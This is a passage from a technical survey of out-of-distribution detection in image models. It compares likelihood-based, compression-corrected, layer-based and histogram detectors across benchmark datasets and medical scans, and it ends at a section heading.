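Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local prediction. They trained two models on CIFAR-10 that predict each pixel from earlier ones. One could use all the earlier pixels, and the other only those within three rows or columns. Both averaged 2.13 bits per dimension on house numbers (SVHN). On CIFAR-10 test images, the full model averaged 3.12 and the local one 3.25. The wider structure that the full model learned from CIFAR-10 therefore saved 0.13 bits on CIFAR-10 and none on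 SVHN. That saving is much smaller than the local model's 1.12-bit gap between the two datasets, which favours SVHN.

A histogram of local pixel differences reproduces much of the deep model Glow's ranking of images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues took the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, used a 100-bin histogram to estimate how common each difference is, and added up the log probabilities over the image. The totals had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images agreed more closely with each other, with rank correlations above 0.96.

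A density model can fit the ID data worse and still be a better detector. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which favour local patterns, with fully connected layers, the fit to Fashion-MNIST got much worse, from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC against MNIST digits rose from 15% to 81%. Changing the input can also help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels, and with CIFAR-10 as ID data it reached an AUROC of 73% against SVHN.

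### Subtracting the compressed file size

If likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is, one remedy is to measure simplicity separately and subtract it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, do this with a lossless compressor such as PNG. They define an image's complexity L(x) as the size of the compressed file in bits, divided by the number of colour values. L(x) is close to zero for a plain blue square and high for random noise, which hardly compresses.

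Across twelve datasets, the correlation between L and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly, by averaging noise images over larger and larger blocks until each was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. A higher S means a more anomalous image.

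The subtraction has a justification in coding theory. A compressor can't give every image a short file, so its file lengths imply a judgement about which images are likely. If it encodes x in B(x) bits, we can treat it as a probability model with

p₀(x) = 2^(−B(x))

Conversely, a model that gives x the probability p(x) could encode it in about −log₂ p(x) bits. With d colour values, L(x) = B(x)/d = −(1/d) log₂ p₀(x), and the score becomes

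S(x) = (1/d) log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

This is a likelihood ratio between a general-purpose compressor and the trained model, with the compressor standing in for the unknown OOD density in the Neyman–Pearson test. Smooth images take few bits to encode under both, so the effect of smoothness largely cancels. The ratio then reflects how many bits the model saves because it was trained on CIFAR-10.

The following illustrative example treats dataset averages that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2021 as values for two single images. The compressor is FLIF, a newer format than PNG.

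| Illustrative image | Model, −log₂ p(x) | Compressed size, L(x) | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.12 | 4.19 | −1.07 |
| House number | 2.13 | 2.93 | −0.80 |

On likelihood alone, the house number looks more normal by 0.99 bits. But its compressed file is 1.26 bits smaller, so its S is 0.27 higher, which correctly ranks it as the more unusual image. Serrà and colleagues mention flagging images with S > 0 as one possible rule. That rule would accept both images here, because a good image model needs fewer bits than FLIF even for unfamiliar images. A threshold set on ID scores avoids this problem.

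### Where the correction works and where it fails

Serrà and colleagues tested the score with Glow and with PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels one after another. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor for S. In the file-size column, larger files count as more anomalous.

| OOD images | Glow likelihood | File size alone | S with Glow | S with PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
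| MNIST digits | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.7% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 35.6% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 62.1% | 41.4% | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 54.8% | 71.6% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 48.3% | 73.6% | 53.5% |

File size alone detects house numbers about as badly as Glow does, with an AUROC of 7.7%. But this means the house number has the smaller file in 92% of pairs with a CIFAR-10 image. If file sizes followed bell curves of equal width, the distance from the average CIFAR-10 file size would give an AUROC of about 86%, similar to Tack and colleagues' smoothness score. House numbers are therefore easy OOD for CIFAR-10, and the deep models failed because they scored house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 images.

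The results for photographs are weaker than they look. Serrà and colleagues computed their ID scores on the models' training images, which a model usually fits slightly better than new ones. With Glow, unseen CIFAR-10 test images treated as anomalies gave an AUROC of 61.8%, although they come from the same distribution as the training images and should give 50%. Part of the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 must come from this same effect. With PNG as the compressor, Serrà and colleagues report 68.3% on CIFAR-100, while Schirrmeister and colleagues measured 57.3% using held-out ID images.

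The choice of compressor also matters. With Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, S reached 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. On house numbers, JPEG2000 was the best of the three. Picking the compressor after seeing such results would leak OOD information into the detector. To avoid this, Serrà and colleagues suggest using whichever compressor makes the smallest file for each image, which in their tests was nearly always FLIF.

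Other choices of ID data expose larger failures. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) repeated the correction with held-out ID images, a newer type of flow, and PNG.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood, AUROC | S with PNG, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 61.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 72.9% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 88.4% |
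| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 22.4% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 7.7% |

The correction improved detection with CIFAR-10 as ID data and worsened it in the other four cases. With SVHN as ID data, the bias towards simple images had helped the detector, and subtracting file size removed part of that advantage. The CelebA results may have a different cause. PNG may compress the shrunken faces about as well as house numbers, even though the flow needs many more bits to encode the faces. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that such failures generally occur because a trained network and PNG exploit the common structure of images differently, so subtracting file size does not completely cancel the effect of that structure.

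Subtraction also assumes that one extra bit in the file exactly offsets one extra bit under the model. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, drop this assumption. They record two numbers for each ID image, its compressed size and the log density of its noise array, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to the pairs. They flag an image as anomalous if its pair is unlikely under this mixture. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave 91.5% on SVHN, 83.2% on CelebA and 88.6% on TinyImageNet. In the same experiments, subtraction with JPEG2000 gave 94.1%, 52.8% and 36.0%. They did not test new classes, which they name as a limitation.

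### Likelihood ratios with a second trained model

A compressor needs no training, but it also can't adapt to the data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace it with a second generative model. They think of an image as a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). The method has three steps:

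1. Train a model p on the ID images.
2. Train a background model p₀ of the same design on damaged copies, in which each pixel has a fixed chance, typically 10% to 20%, of being replaced by a random value.
3. Score a test image by log p(x) − log p₀(x). Here a low score means an anomaly.

The damage is meant to destroy shapes but leave general properties, such as the amount of background, intact. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out.

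Fashion-MNIST suits this idea because clothes and digits both sit on plain black. The share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood, and digits leave more of the picture black than clothes do. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 9.1% to 99.6% with Fashion-MNIST as ID data and MNIST as OOD, and from 9.5% to 93.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Serrà and colleagues' score, using Glow and FLIF, does about as well, with 99.8% and 95.0% in their comparison with earlier methods, and it has no settings to tune. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using a different OOD dataset, though they report that simulated OOD data can be used instead.

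The background model does not work reliably with other model designs. When Osada and colleagues applied the method to flows, it reached only 54.2% on SVHN and 38.3% on TinyImageNet. Other background models have done better on house numbers. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on the large Tiny Images collection and reached 93.9%. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues reached 96.9% on SVHN and 94.9% on CelebA by using their local model as the background, which requires no additional data.

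### Why complexity does not separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection, so a photograph of a kangaroo needs about as many bits as one of a deer. File size alone gave an AUROC of 48.3%. If file sizes in both datasets follow normal distributions with equal variance, this corresponds to a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between their means.

Subtracting file size could still help indirectly by removing variation that both datasets share, which might make a small difference between familiar and unfamiliar classes visible. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the pair in both directions with Glow, so their results can be used to check this.

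| Score | ID CIFAR-10, OOD CIFAR-100 | ID CIFAR-100, OOD CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| Likelihood corrected with PNG | 57.3% | 44.1% |
| Ratio to a Glow trained on Tiny Images | 66.8% | 52.8% |

The corrected score rates CIFAR-100 images as slightly more anomalous whichever dataset the model was trained on, so the 57.3% is not evidence of even modest success. When the model was trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC in the second column was 44.1%, which means that CIFAR-100 images still got the more anomalous score in about 56% of pairs. Only the ratio to the Tiny Images model is above 50% in both directions, and it is still far from reliable.

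Serrà and colleagues point out that some classes, such as certain animals and vehicles, overlap between the two datasets, so CIFAR-100 is not entirely OOD. The overlap can't be the main reason for scores this low, because MSP reached 85.8% on the same pair in Tack and colleagues' experiments.

### Measuring complexity bias in a detector

Bomatter and colleagues check a detector for this bias using only ID images. They plot each CIFAR-10 test image's anomaly score against its PNG file size, fit a quadratic curve, and compute R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve explains. All the images are ID, so a high R² means that the detector scores some familiar images as anomalous because of their complexity. A curve works better than a straight line because a typicality test can give high anomaly scores to both very simple and very complex images.

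They found a strong relationship for likelihood, for the typicality test and for DoSE, a method that combines several statistics from a flow. In a test set of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, the 150 images with the lowest likelihood were all from CIFAR-10. The typicality test had a respectable AUROC of 79.0% on this pair, but the images it ranked as most anomalous were mostly CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

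Their own method showed no such relationship. It uses a flow to turn the image into noise, then tests whether the 3,072 noise values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, as they should for an ID image. The Anderson–Darling test checks whether the values follow that distribution. A second statistic checks for repeating patterns by measuring how unevenly the noise is spread over spatial frequencies. The method converts each statistic to its rank among held-out ID images and uses the higher rank as the anomaly score.

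With CIFAR-10 as ID data, this goodness-of-fit score reached 94.6% on SVHN and 67.1% on CelebA. With CelebA as ID data, where the PNG correction had failed, it reached 98.6% on SVHN and 91.0% on CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues also damaged CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways. Likelihood detected Gaussian noise perfectly but reached only 20% on Gaussian blur and 19% on reduced contrast, which is expected if smoothness and low variance raise likelihood. The goodness-of-fit score reached 91% on noise, 75% on blur and 60% on reduced contrast.

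The Anderson–Darling test is still somewhat sensitive to simple images. It also flags CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, because the flow has trouble turning large areas of constant colour into proper noise. The comparison with faces also depends on how the images are prepared. An earlier detector's AUROC on this pair fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when its developers shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's size instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, so Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces too. All of these tests involve different datasets or damaged images, so they don't show whether a score free of complexity bias is better at detecting new classes.

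## Early and late layers: where in a network easy images are caught

An image classifier is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the outputs, called activations, of the one before. In a convolutional network, the first layers process patches a few pixels wide and respond mainly to edges, colours and fine texture. Later layers combine these activations over wider areas, and the last ones respond mostly to objects and their parts. The early layers therefore compute something close to a simple statistic, and an easy OOD image might already stand out there. MSP and many other post-hoc detectors use only the last one or two layers.

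### A network with five exits

In *MOOD*, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) tried to save computation by letting a detector stop early on easy images. They used MSDNet, a network with five blocks of layers and a small classifier, or exit, after each block. All five exits learn the same classes, but the later ones are more accurate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 65.4% at the first exit to 75.4% at the last.

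MOOD chooses an exit for each image before running the network. It compresses the image as a PNG file and divides the file's length by that of the longest ID file. With k exits, the image goes to exit

I(x) = min(⌈k × L_norm(x)⌉, k)

where L_norm is the normalised length and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An image with a normalised length of 0.32 gives 5 × 0.32 = 1.6, so it goes to exit 2. One with a normalised length of 0.90 gives 4.5 and goes to exit 5. The minimum is needed for images such as noise, whose files can be longer than any ID file.

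At the chosen exit, MOOD computes an energy score. If the exit's outputs for the C classes are z₁ to z_C, the energy is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low energy means that at least one output is large, which suggests an ID image. Unlike MSP, energy depends on the overall size of the outputs and not just the differences between them. With two classes, outputs of 10 and 9 give an MSP of 73%, and so do outputs of 2 and 1. But −E is 10.3 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

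Energies from different exits are not directly comparable, because the typical size of the outputs changes with depth. Suppose that −E averages 8 for ID images at exit 2 and 14 at exit 5. A value of 9 would then be normal at exit 2 and suspiciously low at exit 5. MOOD therefore subtracts the ID average for that exit:

adjusted score at exit i = −Eᵢ(x) − (mean of −Eᵢ over ID images)

A low adjusted score indicates an anomalous image, and the same threshold applies at all five exits. The adjustment aligns the exits' average scores but not their spreads. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it raised the average AUROC from 90.70% to 91.29%.

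Lin and colleagues tested MOOD on ten OOD datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of scenes. It saved 22.02% of the computation on average and up to 71.05% on the simplest images. Sending every image to exit 1 would save about 75%, so nearly all the simplest images must have left there. Compared with always using the last exit, MOOD slightly raised the average AUROC, from 90.48% to 91.26% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and from 84.51% to 84.97% with CIFAR-100. Accuracy on ID images hardly changed.

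The comparison with the last exit overstates MOOD's advantage, because the last exit was not the best one. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, always using exit 3 gave an average AUROC of 92.45% and would save about a third of the computation. MOOD still had the lower FPR95, at 28.3% against 31.0%, and finding out that exit 3 was best would have required OOD images to test on. Choosing exits at random is a fairer comparison. With CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC of 82.98%, about two points below MOOD, so most of MOOD's performance comes from the classifiers and relatively little from using file size to choose the exit.

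### Whether file size measures difficulty

MOOD is based on the idea that images with small files are easy to detect and can exit the network early, while images with large files need the deeper layers. We can test this using the results for individual datasets. The table lists each dataset's average file size, the single exit that detected it best, and MOOD's AUROC, all with CIFAR-10 as ID data. CIFAR-10 images average 2,271 bytes.

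| OOD images | Mean PNG size, bytes | Best fixed exit | AUROC at that exit | MOOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 456 | 5 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 799 | 4 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 917 | 4 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| LSUN (crop) | 1,498 | 3 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 1,736 | 4 | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Textures | 2,165 | 3 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| STL10 | 2,222 | 3 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
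| CIFAR-100 | 2,247 | not reported | not reported | 84% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,255 | 3 | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| iSUN | 2,690 | 2 | 96.1% | 93.0% |
| LSUN (resize) | 2,695 | 2 | 96.1% | 93.3% |

The best exit gets shallower down the table as the files get larger, which is the opposite of what would happen if large files needed deep layers. The resized LSUN images have the largest files, and exit 2 detects them best. The artificial noise that Tack and colleagues found in them makes the files larger but is easy to detect, so MOOD tends to send these images deep into the network when a shallow exit would do better. The results with CIFAR-100 as ID data fit the idea better. The first exit reached only 61.1% on iSUN, compared with 80.7% at the fourth, while exit 2 was best for the cropped LSUN images. There are still exceptions, such as MNIST, for which exit 3 was best.

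How easily MOOD detects a dataset depends on how far its average file size lies from the ID average, in either direction. MOOD's AUROC was 96% on house numbers, whose files average 24% smaller than CIFAR-10's, and 84% on CIFAR-100, whose files average 1% smaller. These two results are consistent with the claim that complexity measures difficulty, but the resized LSUN images have larger files than CIFAR-100 and are easier to detect. Every dataset in the table that differs from CIFAR-10 by more than 400 bytes has an AUROC of about 93% or more, and those within 110 bytes have between 61% and 87%.

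Among the datasets close to the average file size, size explains almost none of the difference in AUROC. STL10, CIFAR-100 and Places365 differ by at most 33 bytes, but their AUROCs are 61%, 84% and 87%. STL10 scores worst because nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so most of its images aren't new in content. For CIFAR-100, the exit rule treats ID and OOD images almost identically, so the 84% must come from what the classifiers learned. That score is ten points above the 74% that Lin and colleagues quote for Serrà and colleagues' file-size correction, but no better than the 85.8% that Tack and colleagues measured for MSP on a different network.

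On several of the simplest datasets, MOOD beat the best fixed exit. This is probably because digits and photographs leave the network at different exits, so the file size affects the final score as well as the amount of computation. Choosing exits by file size can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MOOD accepted 57.7% of MNIST digits, while always using exit 3 would have accepted 24.9%.

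### Digits that late features miss

A detector that uses only late features can miss images that a pixel statistic would catch. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, call this the simplicity paradox. Their main example is a nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), which uses the features just before the classifier's output to measure the distance from a test image to its k-th nearest training image. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its FPR95 on MNIST digits was 31.3%. These white digits on a black background look nothing like colour photographs, and in Serrà and colleagues' experiments, file size alone separated them from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

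How often a detector misses the digits depends heavily on the network. The table gives the FPR95 on MNIST for three networks trained on CIFAR-100. Peng and colleagues propose D-KNN as a remedy.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2.8% | 0.01% | 100.0% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-101 | 82.9% | 62.9% | 98.6% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 19.1% | 100.0% | 83.5% | 54.9% |

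On the WideResNet, energy caught almost every digit that KNN missed, but on the DenseNet, energy accepted most of the digits and KNN caught nearly all of them. No detector in the table is reliable on all three networks, although a detector that measured colour could easily do the task.

### How training can hide a deviation

Peng and colleagues attribute the missed digits to neural collapse, a pattern seen late in classifier training. The features of each class draw closer to the class mean, and the means spread out evenly. Ten class means span at most nine directions around their common centre, so nearly all the feature variation in a network trained on CIFAR-10 lies in nine of several hundred directions. In their WideResNet, the main directions held about 28 times as much variance as all the others combined. The concentration was even greater with CIFAR-100.

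An ordinary distance adds up differences in all directions, so it mostly reflects the main directions. An OOD image may be close to a familiar class in those directions and deviate only in the remaining, or residual, ones. This deviation may be large compared with how little ID images vary there, but it hardly changes the total distance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the distance from an ID image to its neighbour is typically 1.0 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.05 in the residual directions, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An OOD image has distances of 1.0 and 0.15. Its total distance is √(1.0² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.011, compared with about 1.001 for a typical ID image. This difference of 0.01 is tiny next to the standard deviation of 0.3 in the main directions. Measured separately, the residual distance is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.01 = 10 standard deviations above average.

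D-KNN makes this separate measurement:

1. Scale all feature vectors to length one, and use principal component analysis on the training features to find the main directions.
2. Split each feature vector into a main part and a residual part. Add the overall mean back to each and rescale to length one.
3. Find the distance to the k-th nearest training image for each part.
4. Express both distances in standard deviations from their ID averages, and take the mean of the two.

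On the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN reduced the average FPR95 over seven OOD datasets from 36.8% to 26.7%. Most of the gain came from digits and letters. FPR95 fell less on house numbers, from 42.1% to 32.0%, and did not improve on the resized LSUN images. On CIFAR-100 images with added Gaussian noise, D-KNN did slightly better than KNN, with an AUROC of 94.9% compared with 93.4%. The paper's headline comparison is with MSP, which scored 79.7%. On ImageNet, D-KNN reduced KNN's average FPR95 from 57.1% to 54.6%, but ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, reached 53.6%.

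The explanation is plausible for KNN but doesn't explain every result in the table. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little, yet it missed nearly every digit. ViM, an older detector that adds the size of the residual part to the classifier's outputs, accepted 97.0% of the digits on the WideResNet. On the DenseNet, splitting the features made KNN slightly worse on digits.

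Peng and colleagues also prove that the error of a calibrated score vanishes as training compresses the features. If the average distance of OOD images exceeds that of ID images by at least Δ, and ID distances have standard deviation σ, then by Chebyshev's inequality a threshold halfway between the averages wrongly flags at most 4σ²/Δ² of the ID images. This bound goes to zero as σ does if Δ stays fixed. But the proof assumes the gap Δ, so experiments have to establish whether OOD images keep it as the features collapse.

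### A different kind of simplicity bias

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) describe nearly the opposite failure in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*. They use "simplicity bias" to mean that a network relies on local cues that are easy to learn and ignores the rest of the scene. Their example is a picture of a dog, which is a familiar class, and a shark, which is not, in the ocean. An ordinary classifier concentrates on the dog and answers with 52.9% confidence. The image is not simple, and a pixel statistic probably wouldn't help.

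Their method, object co-occurrence analysis (OCO), divides an image's features among six "slots", which learn to cover different objects or parts. Each slot makes its own class prediction. OCO records the combinations that occur in the training images, such as four slots predicting "dog" and two predicting "cat", and scores a test image according to its combination:

- If all slots agree, the score is the confidence of the overall prediction times that of the most confident slot.
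- If the slots disagree in a combination seen in training, the score pairs the dominant class with each of the others. For confidences p and q, a pair scores pq + p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The final score is the average over pairs.
- If the combination is new, the score is the confidence of the most confident slot.

A low score suggests an OOD image. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, 54.9% of ID test images had a familiar combination of several classes, while 67.9% of images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, had a new combination. In the dog and shark example, OCO reduced the confidence to 20.8%.

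Using a vision transformer, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data, OCO averaged an AUROC of 86.0% on five OOD datasets, about two points above the best rival. On SSB-hard, whose new classes are closely related to the familiar ones, it had the lowest FPR95 of the methods tested but still accepted 76.8% of the images. Dai and colleagues note that the fixed number of slots limits performance on small objects. Ahmed and Courville's objection about the bed in the kitchen applies equally to a dog in the sea, so OCO suits users who want the whole scene checked.

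### Gram matrices and the early layers

Reading every layer is another way to catch what the last one misses. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, do this with a statistic that also serves to copy the style of a painting onto a photograph. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which produces a map of where in the image it responds. If F is the table of activations with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

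G = F Fᵀ

The entry of G for channels i and j is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions. It is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places, as when one responds to green and the other to thin vertical edges in a picture of grass. Rearranging the positions leaves G unchanged, so, like a colour histogram, it records what is present but not where.

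To give strong activations more influence, the method also raises every activation to a power p before multiplying, and takes the p-th root of the result, for p from 1 to 10. It then works as follows:

1. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every matrix entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
2. For a test image, look up the ranges for its predicted class. A value inside its range scores zero. A value outside scores its distance from the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit. With a range of 10 to 20, a value of 26 scores (26 − 20)/20 = 0.3.
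3. Add up these deviations within each layer, and divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out ID images.
4. Add up the layers. A high total means an anomalous image.

An image labelled "dog" thus counts as anomalous if its textures and patterns are unlike those of the training images labelled "dog". The method needs no OOD images or retraining.

With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Gram detector had an FPR95 of 2.4% on house numbers, 1.3% on resized TinyImageNet and 0.4% on resized LSUN, while MSP's was between 49% and 59% on each. On CIFAR-100, the Gram detector's FPR95 was 67.2% and its AUROC was 79.0%. Like a pixel statistic, the method detects easy OOD images well but new classes poorly, although it describes texture in far more detail.

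Sastry and Oore also built detectors from one block of layers at a time, and the earlier blocks separated ID from OOD images much better than the later ones. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite when they tested seven kinds of vision network with ImageNet as ID data. Most of the networks detected OOD images best at or near the last layer, and single early layers were generally weak.

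Sastry and Oore compared each layer's activations with ranges recorded at the same layer, while Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed early activations through the network's final classification step. That step had never been trained on early activations, so low scores under this procedure don't show that the early layers lack the information.

Even so, early layers helped when combined with the last one. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, averaging the scores of a few selected layers reduced the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The largest drop was on Textures, from 57.3% to 25.5%, but the result on the scene collection SUN got worse. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the best combination varied between ID datasets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports similar variation in medical images,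 with the best results from early layers on microscope images of tissue and from middle layers on brain scans.

### Foreign objects among almonds and wheat

The Gram detector has its clearest lead on industrial images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed over 3.1 million objects in 444 classes with a prototype sorting machine. The objects, mostly foods such as nuts, grains and beans, slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue light. The classifiers learn one of four tasks, from telling apart seven almond classes to recognising 324 kinds of food. There are four categories of OOD images:

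- near: foods that are not among the classes of the task
- far: non-food objects from the same machine, such as glass, stones and cigarette butts
- extreme: images from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures
- synthetic: 25 types of generated image, including noise, stripes and plain colours

Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 post-hoc detectors. The table gives the FPR95 of six of them, averaged over the four tasks, two kinds of network and three training runs.

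| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| KNN | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 36.9% | 20.4% | 23.7% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| MSP | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

The Gram detector performed best of the 22 in every category. Energy and MSP accepted more than half of the extreme and synthetic images. Energy's AUROC was lower on extreme images (69.3%) than on unfamiliar foods (77.6%), so with a classifier trained on almonds or wheat, Energy could score a landscape as more in-distribution than a bean. This is much stronger evidence than the MNIST results that detectors miss obvious anomalies, because it covers many kinds of image and several tasks.

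A pixel statistic would probably catch most of these images, because every ID photograph has the same blue background, which a landscape or a square of noise lacks. Krumpl and colleagues did not test one, so we can't tell how much the Gram detector's near-perfect score on these two categories improves on what a colour histogram could achieve. The Gram detector's lead on near and far images is more informative, since those objects fall past the same camera and blue light.

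The ranking does not hold on ImageNet, where methods that modify the late activations, such as ReAct, do better. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the controlled photography, which makes the features of each class form tighter clusters and gives a detector clearer ranges to compare against. The results also depend on the network. With ConvNeXt-T, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, ViM accepted 23.4% of near and 21.6% of far images on the almond task, while the Gram detector accepted 36.6% and 41.7%.

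The error rates are also too high for a food factory, which can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product. At a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images, the Gram detector let through 54.6% of near and 36.9% of far OOD images. Some of its mistakes are understandable, such as taking blanched peanuts for almonds. But with a ResNet-18 trained on almonds, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, even at a threshold that accepts only 95% of ID images.

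## Medical scans: intensity histograms against deep detectors

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested six established deep detectors against a histogram of brightness values. Averaged over thirteen tests, the histogram let through fewer OOD scans than any of the six. Krumpl and colleagues did not compare the Gram detector with a pixel statistic.

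The scans come from CT, which measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, and from MRI, which measures radio signals from tissue in a magnetic field. Both produce three-dimensional images made of small boxes called voxels. The networks in this study segment the scans, marking the voxels that belong to a target such as a tumour.

### Thirteen tests on chest and brain scans

The ID data are 883 chest CT scans with lung nodules (small growths) and 239 brain MRI scans with a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve between the ear and the brain. Four fifths of the CT scans and two thirds of the MRI scans serve as training data. The OOD scans cover four kinds of change:

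- Scanner: chest CT and brain MRI scans with the same diseases but from other machines.
- Population: chest CT scans of COVID-19 patients, and brain MRI scans of healthy people and of patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.
- Body region: CT scans of the head and of the abdomen.
- Synthetic artefacts: damaged copies of the ID test scans. Both CT and MRI scans get noise, blur or altered contrast in a random part of the image. The CT scans also get elastic warping. The MRI scans also get simulated patient motion, reduced resolution along one axis, or the stripes that faulty points in the raw signal produce.

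Four of the six deep detectors rely on the segmentation network's uncertainty. Entropy averages the uncertainty of the network's probabilities over the region the network marks as the target. Ensemble measures the disagreement between five separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout does the same for five runs of one network with random parts switched off. G-ODIN is a version of ODIN that modifies the network's output layer and needs no OOD images for tuning.

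The other two were designed for three-dimensional scans. SVD, named after singular value decomposition, summarises the network's features for each scan as a list of numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training scan's list. MOOD-1 reimplements the winner of a 2022 challenge and trains a separate network to find artificial anomalies pasted into normal scans.

### Intensity Histogram Features

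The histogram detector, Intensity Histogram Features (IHF), involves no neural network. It has four steps:

1. Standardise the scan. Resample it to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1.5 mm, cut off extreme intensities, and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. For CT, the limits are −1,350 and 300 Hounsfield units, a usual range for viewing lungs. For MRI, they are the scan's own 1st and 99th percentiles.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, 150 in the first version, and record the share of voxels in each.
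3. Use principal component analysis, fitted to the training histograms, to shorten this list while keeping 99.99% of the variance.
4. Measure how far the shortened list e(x) lies from the training data. One version uses the distance to the nearest training scan:

S_NN(x) = min ‖e(x) − e(t)‖, over all training scans t

The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, with a single mean and covariance for all the training lists.

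Suppose there are only three bins, for dark, medium and bright voxels, and step 3 changes nothing. A training scan of a chest has shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A new chest scan with shares of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.05 is a distance of √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.03 from the training scan. A head scan, with more bone, might have shares of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, for a distance of √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14.

The Mahalanobis version depends on step 3. The shares in each histogram always add up to one, so the covariance matrix of the raw histograms has no exact inverse, which the distance requires. With 150 bins and only about 160 MRI training scans, the matrix's entries would also be unreliable.

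### Histograms do well on MRI and poorly on CT

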